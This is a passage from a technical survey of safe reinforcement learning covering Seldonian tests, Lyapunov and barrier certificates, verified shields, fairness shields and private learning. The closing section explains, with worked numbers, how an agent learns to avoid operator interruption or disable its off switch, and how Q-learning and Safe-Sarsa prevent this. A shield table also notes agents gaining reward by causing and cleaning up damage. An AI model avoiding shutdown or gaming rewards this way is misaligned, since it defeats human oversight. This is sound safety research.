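Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let users define the harms, and make the algorithm prove itself before it changes anything. For each kind of harm, the user supplies a measure $g_i$, which is positive when a policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability $\delta_i$. If the algorithm $a$ turns data $D$ into a policy $a(D)$, it must satisfy

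$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \quad\text{for every } i.$$

Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The algorithm splits its data in two. It uses the first part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and pass the tests, and the second part to test the candidate against each constraint. If the candidate passes every test, the algorithm returns it; otherwise it returns "no solution found". The data is split because a policy chosen for looking safe on some data tends to look safe on that data again, even if it only looked safe by chance.

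In their reinforcement learning example, a policy calculates insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not be more common under a new policy than under the existing one. Across 200 trials, a standard learner often proposed policies that violated this constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian learner never proposed such a policy, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The algorithm was "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that its test relied on a statistical approximation, so it controlled the probability of error only approximately.

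The patient stays on the existing policy while the data accumulate, and stays on it longer if the algorithm returns "no solution found". That result is safe only if the existing policy is acceptable. The method of Thomas and colleagues therefore also depends on a starting policy, although its insulin constraint requires only that the new policy be no worse than that one.

The tests need only a measurement of each harm, so the same procedure can limit an unfair gap between groups or harmful answers from a language model.

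### How many samples the tests need

Suppose each harm has a cost between 0 and 1 per episode, and the designer has $n$ independent episodes from the candidate policy. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Thomas and colleagues use, limits the chance that the true average exceeds the observed average by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr(\text{true average} \ge \text{observed average} + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

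A policy passes if its observed average is at least $\varepsilon$ below the limit. For the chance of an error on any of $m$ constraints to stay below $\delta$, it is enough that $m\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} \le \delta$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one constraint requires about 15,000 episodes, ten require about 26,500, and a hundred require about 38,000. The tests can share the same episodes, so going from one constraint to ten requires only 77% more data. Greater precision requires a much larger increase, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of episodes.

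In practice, the algorithm can need many more episodes, because the designer wants to avoid running the untested candidate. The data therefore usually come from the existing policy, and the algorithm weights each episode by the candidate's probability of producing it divided by the existing policy's. This is the ratio SPoRt limits. If a weight can be as large as 10, the weighted costs range from 0 to 10, and Hoeffding's inequality requires a hundred times as many episodes, or about 1.5 million for one constraint.

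Repeated tests also raise the chance of accepting an unsafe policy. If a designer tests twenty unsafe candidates on fresh data, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An algorithm that keeps releasing new policies as it learns therefore has to divide the allowed error probability $\delta$ among all its attempts.

### What the budgets cannot settle

Budgets that can be met separately may be impossible to meet together. Suppose the robot must vacuum for at least 20 minutes a day to keep the crumbs within budget, but the noise budget allows only 15. If it vacuums for $x$ minutes, it exceeds the noise budget by $x-15$ and falls short on cleaning by $20-x$. These amounts always add up to 5, so if each budget has a penalty weight, the sum of the two weights rises by at least $5\eta$ every day, whatever the robot does, and the weights never settle.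 Müller and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that some policy meets every budget with room to spare.

When no good policy exists, a Seldonian algorithm would probably return "no solution found", which is correct. But it returns the same result when a good policy exists and there are too few data to confirm it, so the user cannot tell whether to collect more data or relax a budget.

A policy can meet every budget and still cause a lot of harm. A violation rate of 1% allows 10,000 violations in a million episodes. Ten separate harms at 1% each could affect 100,000 of those episodes if they never coincide. If the designer instead sets a budget of one violation in a million episodes, confirming with 95% confidence that the policy meets it takes about three million independent test episodes without a violation.

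## Stability and safe operation of physical systems

Speeds, angles and forces vary continuously, so a shield that works from a list of states has to round them. Control engineers often avoid listing states by using a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. If the number changes in the right way from every state, one proof covers every run. A Lyapunov function is used to prove that a system returns to a resting point, and a barrier function is used to prove that it stays within bounds.

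### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function $v$ is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If $f(x,\pi(x))$ is the state that follows $x$ under policy $\pi$, the condition is

$$v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < v(x) \quad\text{for every } x \neq 0 \text{ with } v(x) \le c.$$

If the dynamics are continuous, a system that starts with $v \le c$ keeps $v$ at or below $c$ and gradually approaches the resting point. Suppose a robot carries a tray tilted by $x$ degrees, with $v(x) = x^2$ and $c = 100$. If the policy halves the tilt at every step, the tray approaches level from any starting tilt up to 10 degrees. Returning to rest resembles an eventually-property, but it needs no deadline here because $v$ must fall at every step, and any step where it doesn't can be detected immediately.

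Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, introduced an algorithm that improves a policy while keeping such a proof. It starts with a Lyapunov function, a policy that works near the resting point, and a statistical model that gives an error range for each prediction. It then repeats three steps:

1. It adjusts the policy and finds the largest $c$ for which $v$ falls even in the worst case within the error range. It checks this on a grid, with a margin that covers the gaps between grid points.
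2. Among the actions whose worst predicted outcome still has $v \le c$, it tries the one it is most uncertain about.
3. It updates the model. The error ranges shrink, so the next $c$ can be larger.

At a tilt of 6 degrees, the agent can try an action that should lead to a tilt between 7 and 9 degrees, because the policy can level the tray from there, but it cannot try one that could lead to 11 degrees. An exploratory action can therefore raise $v$. The proof guarantees that while the agent explores, it stays within the tilts from which the policy can level the tray. It guarantees a return to level only once the agent stops exploring and follows the policy.

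The guarantee holds throughout learning with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes that the system is deterministic, that its behaviour changes no faster than a known rate between nearby states, and that the error ranges are correct. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it back from large angles. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. To speed up learning, the researchers used error ranges that hold with high probability at each state separately, which is weaker than the theorem requires.

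### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ is non-negative at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. At every safe state, the agent must choose an action $u$ that satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Then $h$ at time $t$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which is never negative. If $h$ is a robot's distance from a staircase and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second from half a metre away.

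This restricts exploration mainly near the edge of the safe region, and the agent never has to return to a resting point. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to enforce the condition, which is a safety filter that replaces the learner's action with the closest permitted one.

### Proofs from a theorem prover

Another approach is to describe the controller and the physics in a formal language, and have a theorem prover check that they are safe together. The statement to prove has the form

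$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\,\text{plant})^*]\,\text{safe}.$$

The formal guarantee is that a run starting in a state that satisfies "init" stays safe however many times the controller acts and the physical equations then run. The controller description can allow many actions, such as any acceleration that leaves the robot room to brake. At speed $v$ with maximum braking $B$, the robot needs more than $v^2/(2B)$ of free space, which is 2 metres at 2 metres per second and braking of 1 metre per second squared. Software turns the proved description into a monitor that checks each action the learner proposes.

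*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this to agents that see only images. An object detector estimates the positions of dangerous objects, and the proof allows for errors up to a fixed distance. If the monitor rejects an action, the software picks a safe one at random. The experiments compared a standard learning algorithm, PPO, with and without the monitor:

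| Task | Unsafe actions in training, PPO alone | With monitor | Reward, PPO alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Xs and avoiding Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up messes | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, so an agent can earn extra reward by causing damage and cleaning it up. The monitor blocks this without changing the reward. The guarantee depends on the detector's error limit and the accuracy of the physical model. It also assumes that every safe action leads to a state where another safe action is available.

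*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) had already relaxed the need for a single correct model. Its agent starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. For example, the models might differ on whether an obstacle stands still, moves in a straight line or moves in a circle. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and discards a model when an observation contradicts it. If one of the models is accurate, it is never discarded, so its restrictions keep the agent safe.

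Fulton and Platzer's method requires one accurate candidate model and, at every step, an action that is safe under all remaining candidates. One version of the algorithm favours actions that help distinguish between the models, so that it can drop unnecessary restrictions sooner. In a simulated cruise-control task where the car's response to acceleration was uncertain, the method had no crashes over 1,000 episodes, while an earlier method had 204.

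### Updating the shield during training

A fixed shield can hold back a learner that has become better than the policy behind the shield. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, present Revel, which updates the shield as the agent learns. It combines a neural network $f$, a simpler policy $g$, and a region $\phi$ that $g$ provably never leaves:

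$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s,f(s)) \subseteq \phi,\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $P^{\#}(s,a)$ is the set of all states that action $a$ could lead to in the worst case. The network can change freely because $g$ takes over whenever the network's action might lead outside $\phi$. Revel periodically fits a new $g$ to imitate the current policy and proves it safe with a new region. It uses piecewise-linear policies for $g$ because existing tools could not verify any of the neural networks within half an hour.

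Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten control tasks. Two algorithms without worst-case guarantees, DDPG and CPO, each violated the safety requirement in eight tasks. Revel outperformed a fixed shield on four tasks. However, updating the shield took 74% to 97% of the training time in eight of the ten tasks. The researchers also had to build a worst-case model of each environment and a safe starting policy by hand.

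### Three ways to correct an action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compares three ways to keep a learner within a verified set of actions. Suppose a robot can normally choose any speed from −1 to 1 metre per second, but near the stairs only speeds from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe, and the learner chooses 0.9.

- Masking limits the learner's choice in advance. Their version for continuous actions shrinks the whole range, so 0.9 becomes 0.45.
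- Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, such as stopping or a random speed within the safe range.
- Projection picks the closest safe action, here 0.5. Barrier-function filters work this way.

In tests with five learning algorithms on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all three methods kept the agent safe throughout training, while the unprotected algorithms violated safety constraints. Replacement earned the most reward on average and needed fewer corrections than projection. Projection tends to leave the agent at the edge of the safe set, with few safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the software unable to find any permitted action.

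In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty for each correction improved both replacement and projection, whereas penalties led to worse routes in Alshiekh and colleagues' 15×9 grid. The difference may be due to the tasks, since Krasowski and colleagues rewarded agents for staying near a resting point, which also keeps them away from the edge of the safe set.

### When two barrier conditions conflict

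Suppose a robot is moving diagonally towards a corner, with a staircase to the east and a glass door to the north. It is 1.2 metres from each and approaches each at 1 metre per second. Its wheels can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared in total.

The controller sets the robot's acceleration, which changes the distance only through the speed, so the barrier condition has to be applied twice, with constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Using the formula in Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, a robot at distance $d$ with approach speed $w$ must brake at a rate of at least

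$$(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,w - \alpha_1\alpha_2\,d.$$

With both constants equal to 1, this is $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$ in each direction. The robot can meet either condition alone, but meeting both requires total braking of $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.8^2} \approx 1.13$, which exceeds the limit, so no action is permitted, as with the two separate shields at the junction.

The robot can still avoid a crash. If it brakes fully along its path, it stops after 1 metre, about 0.7 metres closer to each hazard. The barrier conditions are stricter than necessary. Raising $\alpha_2$ to 2 fixes the problem by reducing the required braking to 0.6 in each direction, or 0.85 in total. At 1 metre from each hazard, though, the robot must brake at 1 in each direction whatever the value of $\alpha_2$, so changing $\alpha_2$ cannot help. For linear systems with linear limits, Mousavi and colleagues compute which values work across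 a whole region and identify conflicts that no value can remove.

A common workaround is to relax one condition. If the robot brakes at 0.8 for the staircase, it has 0.6 left for the door, 0.2 less than required. The proof for the staircase still holds as long as the filter keeps meeting the staircase condition, but the proof for the door no longer holds. If the shortfall never exceeds 0.2 and both constants are 1, the robot is still guaranteed to go no more than 20 centimetres past the door. Without a limit on the shortfall, there is no guarantee for the door.

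The conflict comes from the braking limit. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) proves that upper and lower limits on several quantities are always compatible if the controls can adjust each quantity independently. The robot's two distances meet this requirement, but the theorem does not cover limits on force.

Ong and colleagues study a different combination, in which a system must stay in at least one of several safe regions. If the system can stay in each region forever, it can also stay in their union forever, but it may not be able to stay in their overlap. Their filter lets a system move between regions under a single control rule if the regions' conditions meet a compatibility requirement. In simulated spacecraft with weak thrusters, the filter greatly enlarged the area where the craft could operate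 safely.

### One certificate for reaching a goal and avoiding danger

A robot that must reach its charger without falling down the stairs needs both a Lyapunov function $V$ and a barrier function. The two can conflict if the only way to the charger leads towards the stairs. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) gives conditions under which a single function can replace both.

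Liu writes the barrier as a danger score $H$, with $H \le 1$ at safe states. The two functions are strictly compatible if some action lowers $V$ at every safe state other than the goal, and if, at the edge of the safe region, a single action lowers both $V$ and $H$. After rescaling $V$, they can be joined into

$$W = (1-b)\,V + b\,H,$$

where $b$ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises smoothly to 1 at its edge. The safe region is then exactly the set where $W \le 1$, and from every safe state except the goal, some action lowers $W$. A controller that always lowers $W$ therefore approaches the goal without ever leaving the safe region.

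*Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) developed this construction, and Liu added limits on force. A solver checks that the functions are compatible across the whole region before they are joined. In an example with the control limited to between −1 and 1, the verified region was larger than those from two earlier methods.

The same construction can include several danger scores by combining them into a smooth approximation of their maximum:

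$$H = \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\tau H_i}.$$

This approximation exceeds the true maximum by at most $(\ln N)/\tau$. With ten rules and $\tau = 50$, the difference is at most 0.046, so each limit tightens by less than 5%. The solver must still check the combined function, and the check can fail if the rules conflict.

These compatibility results assume known dynamics. With a learned model like Berkenkamp and colleagues', if the error ranges hold at all states at once, as with robust shields, adding a second certificate would not lower the confidence. But the starting policy would have to satisfy both certificates, and the agent could explore only where both permit it.

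## Fairness and privacy during learning

Suppose a bank's software is learning which loan applications to approve. One rejection cannot show whether the software treats two groups alike, because that also depends on its decisions about other applicants. Privacy depends on a comparison too, because the software reveals whether an applicant repaid her loan if its later decisions would have been noticeably different had she not repaid. Fairness and privacy are therefore hyperproperties, or properties of sets of runs, which a monitor of single runs cannot enforce.

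### Fairness over a fixed number of decisions

One way around this is to treat a long series of decisions about many people as a single run. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, do this for a classifier that recommends approving or rejecting people one at a time. One of their fairness measures, demographic parity, compares approval rates. If $n_a$ people from group A have applied and $n_{a1}$ of them got approval, and similarly for group B, the requirement after $T$ decisions is

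$$\left|\frac{n_{a1}}{n_a}-\frac{n_{b1}}{n_b}\right| \le \kappa.$$

The fairness limit is checked after a fixed number of decisions, so it is a safety property of the whole series, and four counters are enough to check it. The shield receives each applicant's group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost of changing that recommendation, then makes the final decision. It must keep every possible series within the limit at the lowest expected cost.

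The calculation works backwards from the last decision. After $T$ decisions, the remaining cost $v$ is zero if the gap is within $\kappa$ and infinite otherwise. For earlier counter values $n$,

$$v(n)=\sum_{(g,r,c)}\theta(g,r,c)\,\min\big\{v(n_{\text{follow}}),\; v(n_{\text{change}})+c\big\},$$

where $\theta$ is the probability that the next applicant is from group $g$ with recommendation $r$ and cost of change $c$, and $n_{\text{follow}}$ and $n_{\text{change}}$ are the counters after the shield follows or changes the recommendation.

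Suppose the bank decides four applications and allows a gap of 50 percentage points. Each applicant is equally likely to come from group A or group B. The classifier recommends approving everyone from A and rejecting everyone from B, and each changed recommendation carries a penalty of 1. The first applicant is from A, and the shield approves him. The second is from B.

| Decision on the second applicant | Cost now | Expected later cost | Total |
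|---|---|---|---|
| Reject, as recommended | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Approve | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

If the shield rejects her, it has to change the third decision whoever applies, and the fourth half the time. For example, if it approved a third applicant from A and the fourth also came from A, no decision on the fourth could bring the gap below 67 points. The shield approves her because it then needs another change only if the last two applicants are both from B.

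The number of possible histories grows exponentially with $T$, but the shield only needs the counters. For 100 decisions, the counters can take about 4.6 million combinations of values.

Cano and colleagues tested five ways of training a classifier on four standard datasets, including one on credit and one on reoffending. Without a shield, the classifiers broke the demographic parity limit in 44% of cases. In 65% of cases, they broke a limit on equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who deserved approval. With a shield, they never broke either limit. At a limit of 10 percentage points, enforcing demographic parity lowered accuracy by at most 9 points on average in any setting, while enforcing equal opportunity lowered it by between 2 and 60 points.

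A limit that holds in every series is much stricter than one that holds on average. If 99 people from group A have applied and nobody from B, the last applicant could still be from B, which would make B's approval rate 0% or 100%. With a limit of 10 points, the shield must therefore have approved almost everyone from A or almost no one.

Decisions can also be fair in each period but unfair overall. Suppose one person from group A and 49 from group B apply in the first period, and the bank rejects them all. In the second period, 49 from A and one from B apply, and the bank approves them all. The two groups' approval rates are equal in each period, but over both periods the bank has approved 98% of group A and 2% of group B. Cano and colleagues therefore also built a shield that recalculates its decisions at the start of each period, using all past counts. It met the limit in every test run,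 although for equal opportunity the conditions of its proof held in only about half of the runs. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) conjectures that the least intrusive shield for an endless series of periods has no finite description.

These tests used fully trained classifiers. For a fixed number of decisions, however, the guarantee holds even if $\theta$ is inaccurate, as long as $\theta$ gives both groups a nonzero probability of applying. The shield should therefore also work for a classifier that is still learning, although it might change more decisions than necessary.

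### Fairness in long-term outcomes

Equal loan approval rates can still lead to unequal outcomes, since the same loan may help one group more than another. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the difference between two groups' expected total rewards. Each group has its own transition probabilities, which the agent must learn.

Like DOPE, their algorithm relies on a worst-case estimate and a safe starting policy. It estimates the reward gap between two groups as the highest plausible reward for one minus the lowest for the other, and this estimate must be at most $\epsilon$. The starting policy's gap must be known to be at most some $\epsilon_0 < \epsilon$. With high probability, no policy used in training then exceeds the limit $\epsilon$, and for large $K$ regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}/(\epsilon-\epsilon_0)$. *Reinforcement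 Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) guarantees only that unfairness shrinks towards zero as training continues.

Song and colleagues also tested whether fairness on one task carries over to another. In a small simulated river, an agent earned reward for reaching the right-hand end in the first task and for passing the third of seven positions in the second. Both tasks required swimming right from the same starting point. An earlier algorithm that enforced fairness only on the first task was significantly unfair on the second. Their algorithm stayed fair on both because its constraints covered both tasks.

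### Joint differential privacy

Suppose a clinic's software learns which drugs to recommend, and each patient's treatment is one episode. If patient 57 reacts badly to a drug and the software stops recommending it, the next patient might guess that an earlier patient had a bad reaction.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about a patient by requiring the software's output to be almost equally likely whatever that patient's data are. In its ordinary form, this requirement also covers the recommendations made to that patient, so the software could hardly respond to her symptoms. He and Zhou (2026) explain in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that regret then grows in proportion to the number of patients, even in problems with one step per episode.

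Joint differential privacy leaves out the patient's own recommendations. Vietri, Balle and colleagues (2020), in *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees*, define it for reinforcement learning as follows. Let $U$ and $U'$ be two sequences of patients that differ only in patient $t$, and let $M_{-t}(U)$ be the final policy together with all recommendations to the other patients. For every $t$, every such pair and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

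$$\Pr[M_{-t}(U)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{-t}(U')\in E].$$

Changing one patient's data can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but up to 148 times more likely when $\varepsilon = 5$. The limit holds even if all the other patients share what they know.

Protecting against this kind of sharing takes more than one random number. Suppose the software publishes a running count of bad reactions and adds the same random number each time to disguise it. Patient 56 sees 43 and patient 58 sees 45. If patient 58 knows that she reacted badly, the two patients can calculate $45-43-1=1$, which reveals that patient 57 also reacted badly.

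Vietri and colleagues' algorithm, PUCB, avoids this with a different kind of counter. The counters add separate noise to the totals for blocks of patients, then build each running count from a few of these totals. With 1,000 patients, each person's data enters only about ten blocks, so a modest amount of noise is enough to protect privacy.

PUCB keeps such counters for how often it takes each action in each state, where the action leads and how much reward it earns. Earlier patients affect the policy only through these counts, so keeping the counts private makes the policy private. One patient can change only a few counters at each step, so the noise grows with the length of an episode rather than the total number of counters. PUCB also enlarges its exploration bonus to allow for the noise. The privacy protection has to be part of the learner's memory because no single recommendation is revealing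 on its own.

### What privacy costs

Later work reduced the extra regret caused by privacy. *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) introduced DP-UCBVI, which estimates uncertainty more precisely. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (Richard, 2026) studies a stricter requirement in which patients add noise to their own data before sending it, so they don't have to trust the clinic.

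The table gives regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and omits constants and logarithmic factors. Richard's results hold for $\varepsilon \le 1$ and assume the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode.

| Type of privacy | Result | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lower bound | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ |
| Joint | PUCB (Vietri and colleagues) | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^3/\varepsilon$ |
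| Joint | DP-UCBVI (Qiao and Wang) | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^3/\varepsilon$ |
| Joint | Lower bound (Vietri and colleagues) | $\sqrt{SAHK}+SAH/\varepsilon$ |
| Local | Best algorithm (Richard) | $H^2S^2\sqrt{AK}/\varepsilon$ |
| Local | Lower bound (Richard) | $HS\sqrt{AK}/\varepsilon$ |

Qiao and Wang list the first term of PUCB's bound as larger than DP-UCBVI's by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. Lu, Gajane and colleagues (2026) write in *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* that DP-UCBVI still has the best known bound for joint privacy.

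With joint privacy, $\varepsilon$ appears only in a term that does not grow with $K$, so its share of the regret eventually becomes negligible, but this can take a long time. With 10 states, two actions, five steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, the two terms in the bound for DP-UCBVI are equal after 250,000 patients, or after 25 million if $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Local privacy instead multiplies the main term of the regret. Chowdhury and Zhou (2021) had already found this difference in *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes*. Without privacy, the best regret in Richard's setting is about $H\sqrt{SAK}$, so his lower bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{S}/\varepsilon$. For 10 states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is about 32, so the learner would need roughly 1,000 times as many patients to reach the same average loss.

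All of these bounds are for environments small enough to list every state. For larger ones, He and Zhou proved the first regret bound under joint privacy that does not require a table of states or a linear model. Privacy adds a term to the bound that grows as $K^{3/5}$. They also found gaps in two earlier proofs of $\sqrt{K}$ growth for a class of linear models.

Some algorithms already add random noise to explore. Lu and colleagues prove that this noise alone gives one of them joint privacy, assuming that two patients' data can differ only in their rewards. However, the resulting $\varepsilon$ grows with the number of patients. In the example with 10 states, it exceeds 30 after 1,000 patients, which would allow one person's data to change a probability by a factor of more than ten trillion.

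### Learning from a hyperproperty

Fairness and privacy each required their own method. A more general approach is to write the comparison between runs as a formula and train an agent to satisfy it. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) does this with HyperLTL, which extends LTL with the quantifiers "for every run" and "there is a run". In one example, a firefighter and a medic work in a burning area. For every path the firefighter takes, there must be a path for the medic that reaches all the victims, stays near the firefighter and avoids each burning zone until the fire there is out.

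HypRL first replaces "there is a path" with a function that computes the medic's path from the firefighter's. It then scores each pair of paths by how far it is from breaking the formula. For example, if the medic and firefighter must always stay less than 3 cells apart, distances of 1, 2 and 4 score 2, 1 and −1. Because the limit must always hold, the pair gets the lowest of these scores, −1. An ordinary learning algorithm then uses the pairs' scores as rewards.

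Hsu and colleagues prove that optimal policies for the converted problem also have the highest possible probability of satisfying the original formula. They do not prove that training finds such policies, and their method, HypRL, does not limit violations during training.

In one experiment, two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared an ordinary learner, the same learner with a shield, and the same learner with HypRL. The table shows average steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes.

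| Map | Ordinary: steps | Collisions | Shield: steps | Collisions | HypRL: steps | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 | 0.19 | 17.4 | 0 | 7.6 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 | 0.28 | 75.2 | 0 | 11.9 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 | 0.01 | 11.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 | 0.20 | 33.5 | 0 | 23.2 | 0 |

HypRL found much shorter routes on three maps. On two of them, it also had slightly more collisions than the ordinary learner, though the differences are within statistical error. If a requirement includes something that must never happen, such as a collision, a designer who needs certainty should still use a shield for that part.

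### Adding safety to privacy or fairness

A designer can add a fixed shield to a private learner such as PUCB and keep both guarantees. The shield works regardless of what the learner has learned, so the noise added for privacy cannot weaken it. The privacy guarantee holds because of the billboard lemma, which Lu and colleagues also use. Under this lemma, if a message computed from everyone's data is differentially private, then actions computed from that message and a patient's own data are jointly private. A shield that uses only the current patient's state meets this condition, but one built from earlier patients' records would need its own noise.

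Privacy reduces performance more when the agent must learn what is safe. *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (Zibaie, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) studies one-step decisions, such as a coordinator setting electricity prices for households whose reactions are unknown. Total demand must stay within the grid's limits from the first day, and each household adds noise to its response before reporting it. The coordinator starts with prices known to be safe, then uses only prices that are safe for every plausible household response.

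Safety holds in every round with high probability, but the noise means the coordinator must allow for a wider range of possible responses, so it can use fewer prices and its regret rises. If responses lie between −1 and 1, $\varepsilon = 1$ and the privacy limit may fail with probability 0.00001, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 9.7. If the ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1, the coordinator needs roughly 95 times as many observations for the same precision. The privacy guarantee covers each response separately, so a household that responds every day reveals more over time. *Differentially Private Linear Programming* (2025) hides which states are hazardous while still guaranteeing a safety constraint, but it computes a policy from known data instead of learning one.

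Fairness shields can conflict with privacy. In the bank example, suppose the third applicant is from group B. If the second was also from B, the shield rejects the third. If the second was from A, the shield must approve the third, because otherwise the gap could become impossible to close. If the third applicant knows the shield's rules and the first applicant's group, she can infer the second applicant's group from her own result. Her approval has probability 0 in one case and 1 in the other, which violates joint differential privacy for every $\varepsilon$.

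Adding noise to the counters would help hide the second applicant's group, but the shield would need a safety margin, or its guarantee would hold only with high probability. Approving everyone would satisfy both requirements exactly but make the classifier useless to the bank.

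## Agents that do not learn to avoid interruption

A shield can stop a robot from blocking its off switch, but it can't stop the robot from learning that being switched off reduces its reward. Some learning algorithms provably do not learn this, or at least do not act on it in the long run.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduced the problem with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. The rewards describe the task correctly, but the interruptions change what the robot learns from them. A robot could learn to disable its off switch for the same reason. A safely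 interruptible agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

### When avoiding the operator pays

Orseau and Armstrong show the problem in an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action $a$ earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in place. In the second state, $a$ earns 1 again, but an operator sometimes forces the agent to take $b$, which earns 0. The operator never interrupts the agent in the first state.

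Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, and staying in the first state is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, always choosing $a$ is worth less than

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + \dots) = 1.75.$$

The middle term halves the reward for the second step, and the bracketed term includes no interruptions after that. Even under this favorable assumption, staying away from the operator now earns more. A learner that accurately predicts its own reward will therefore avoid interruption, and improving its predictions does not prevent this.

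### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the one the operator imposes, such as "stop moving", the agent follows

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

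Here $I(s)$ describes when the operator calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys the call at time $t$.

The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 such that, with probability one,

$$V^{\pi^*}_t - V^{\pi}_t \to 0.$$

Starting from the situation the agent has reached, $V^{\pi}_t$ is the value of following $\pi$ without further interruptions, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The agent must therefore learn to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again. In a weaker version of the definition, only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero.

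Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, already has this property. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state. After taking action $a$, receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Q-learning's update uses the maximum value over the actions available in the next state, regardless of which one the agent takes. In the two-state example, it therefore values $a$ in the first state at $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ and $b$ at $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$, however often the operator intervenes.

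A similar algorithm, Sarsa, moves its estimate towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a_{t+1})$, where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the agent actually takes next. If the operator forces that action, its low value enters the estimate, so Sarsa values $a$ at less than 1.75 and learns to stay in the first state. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe-Sarsa, which draws the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has forced a different one.

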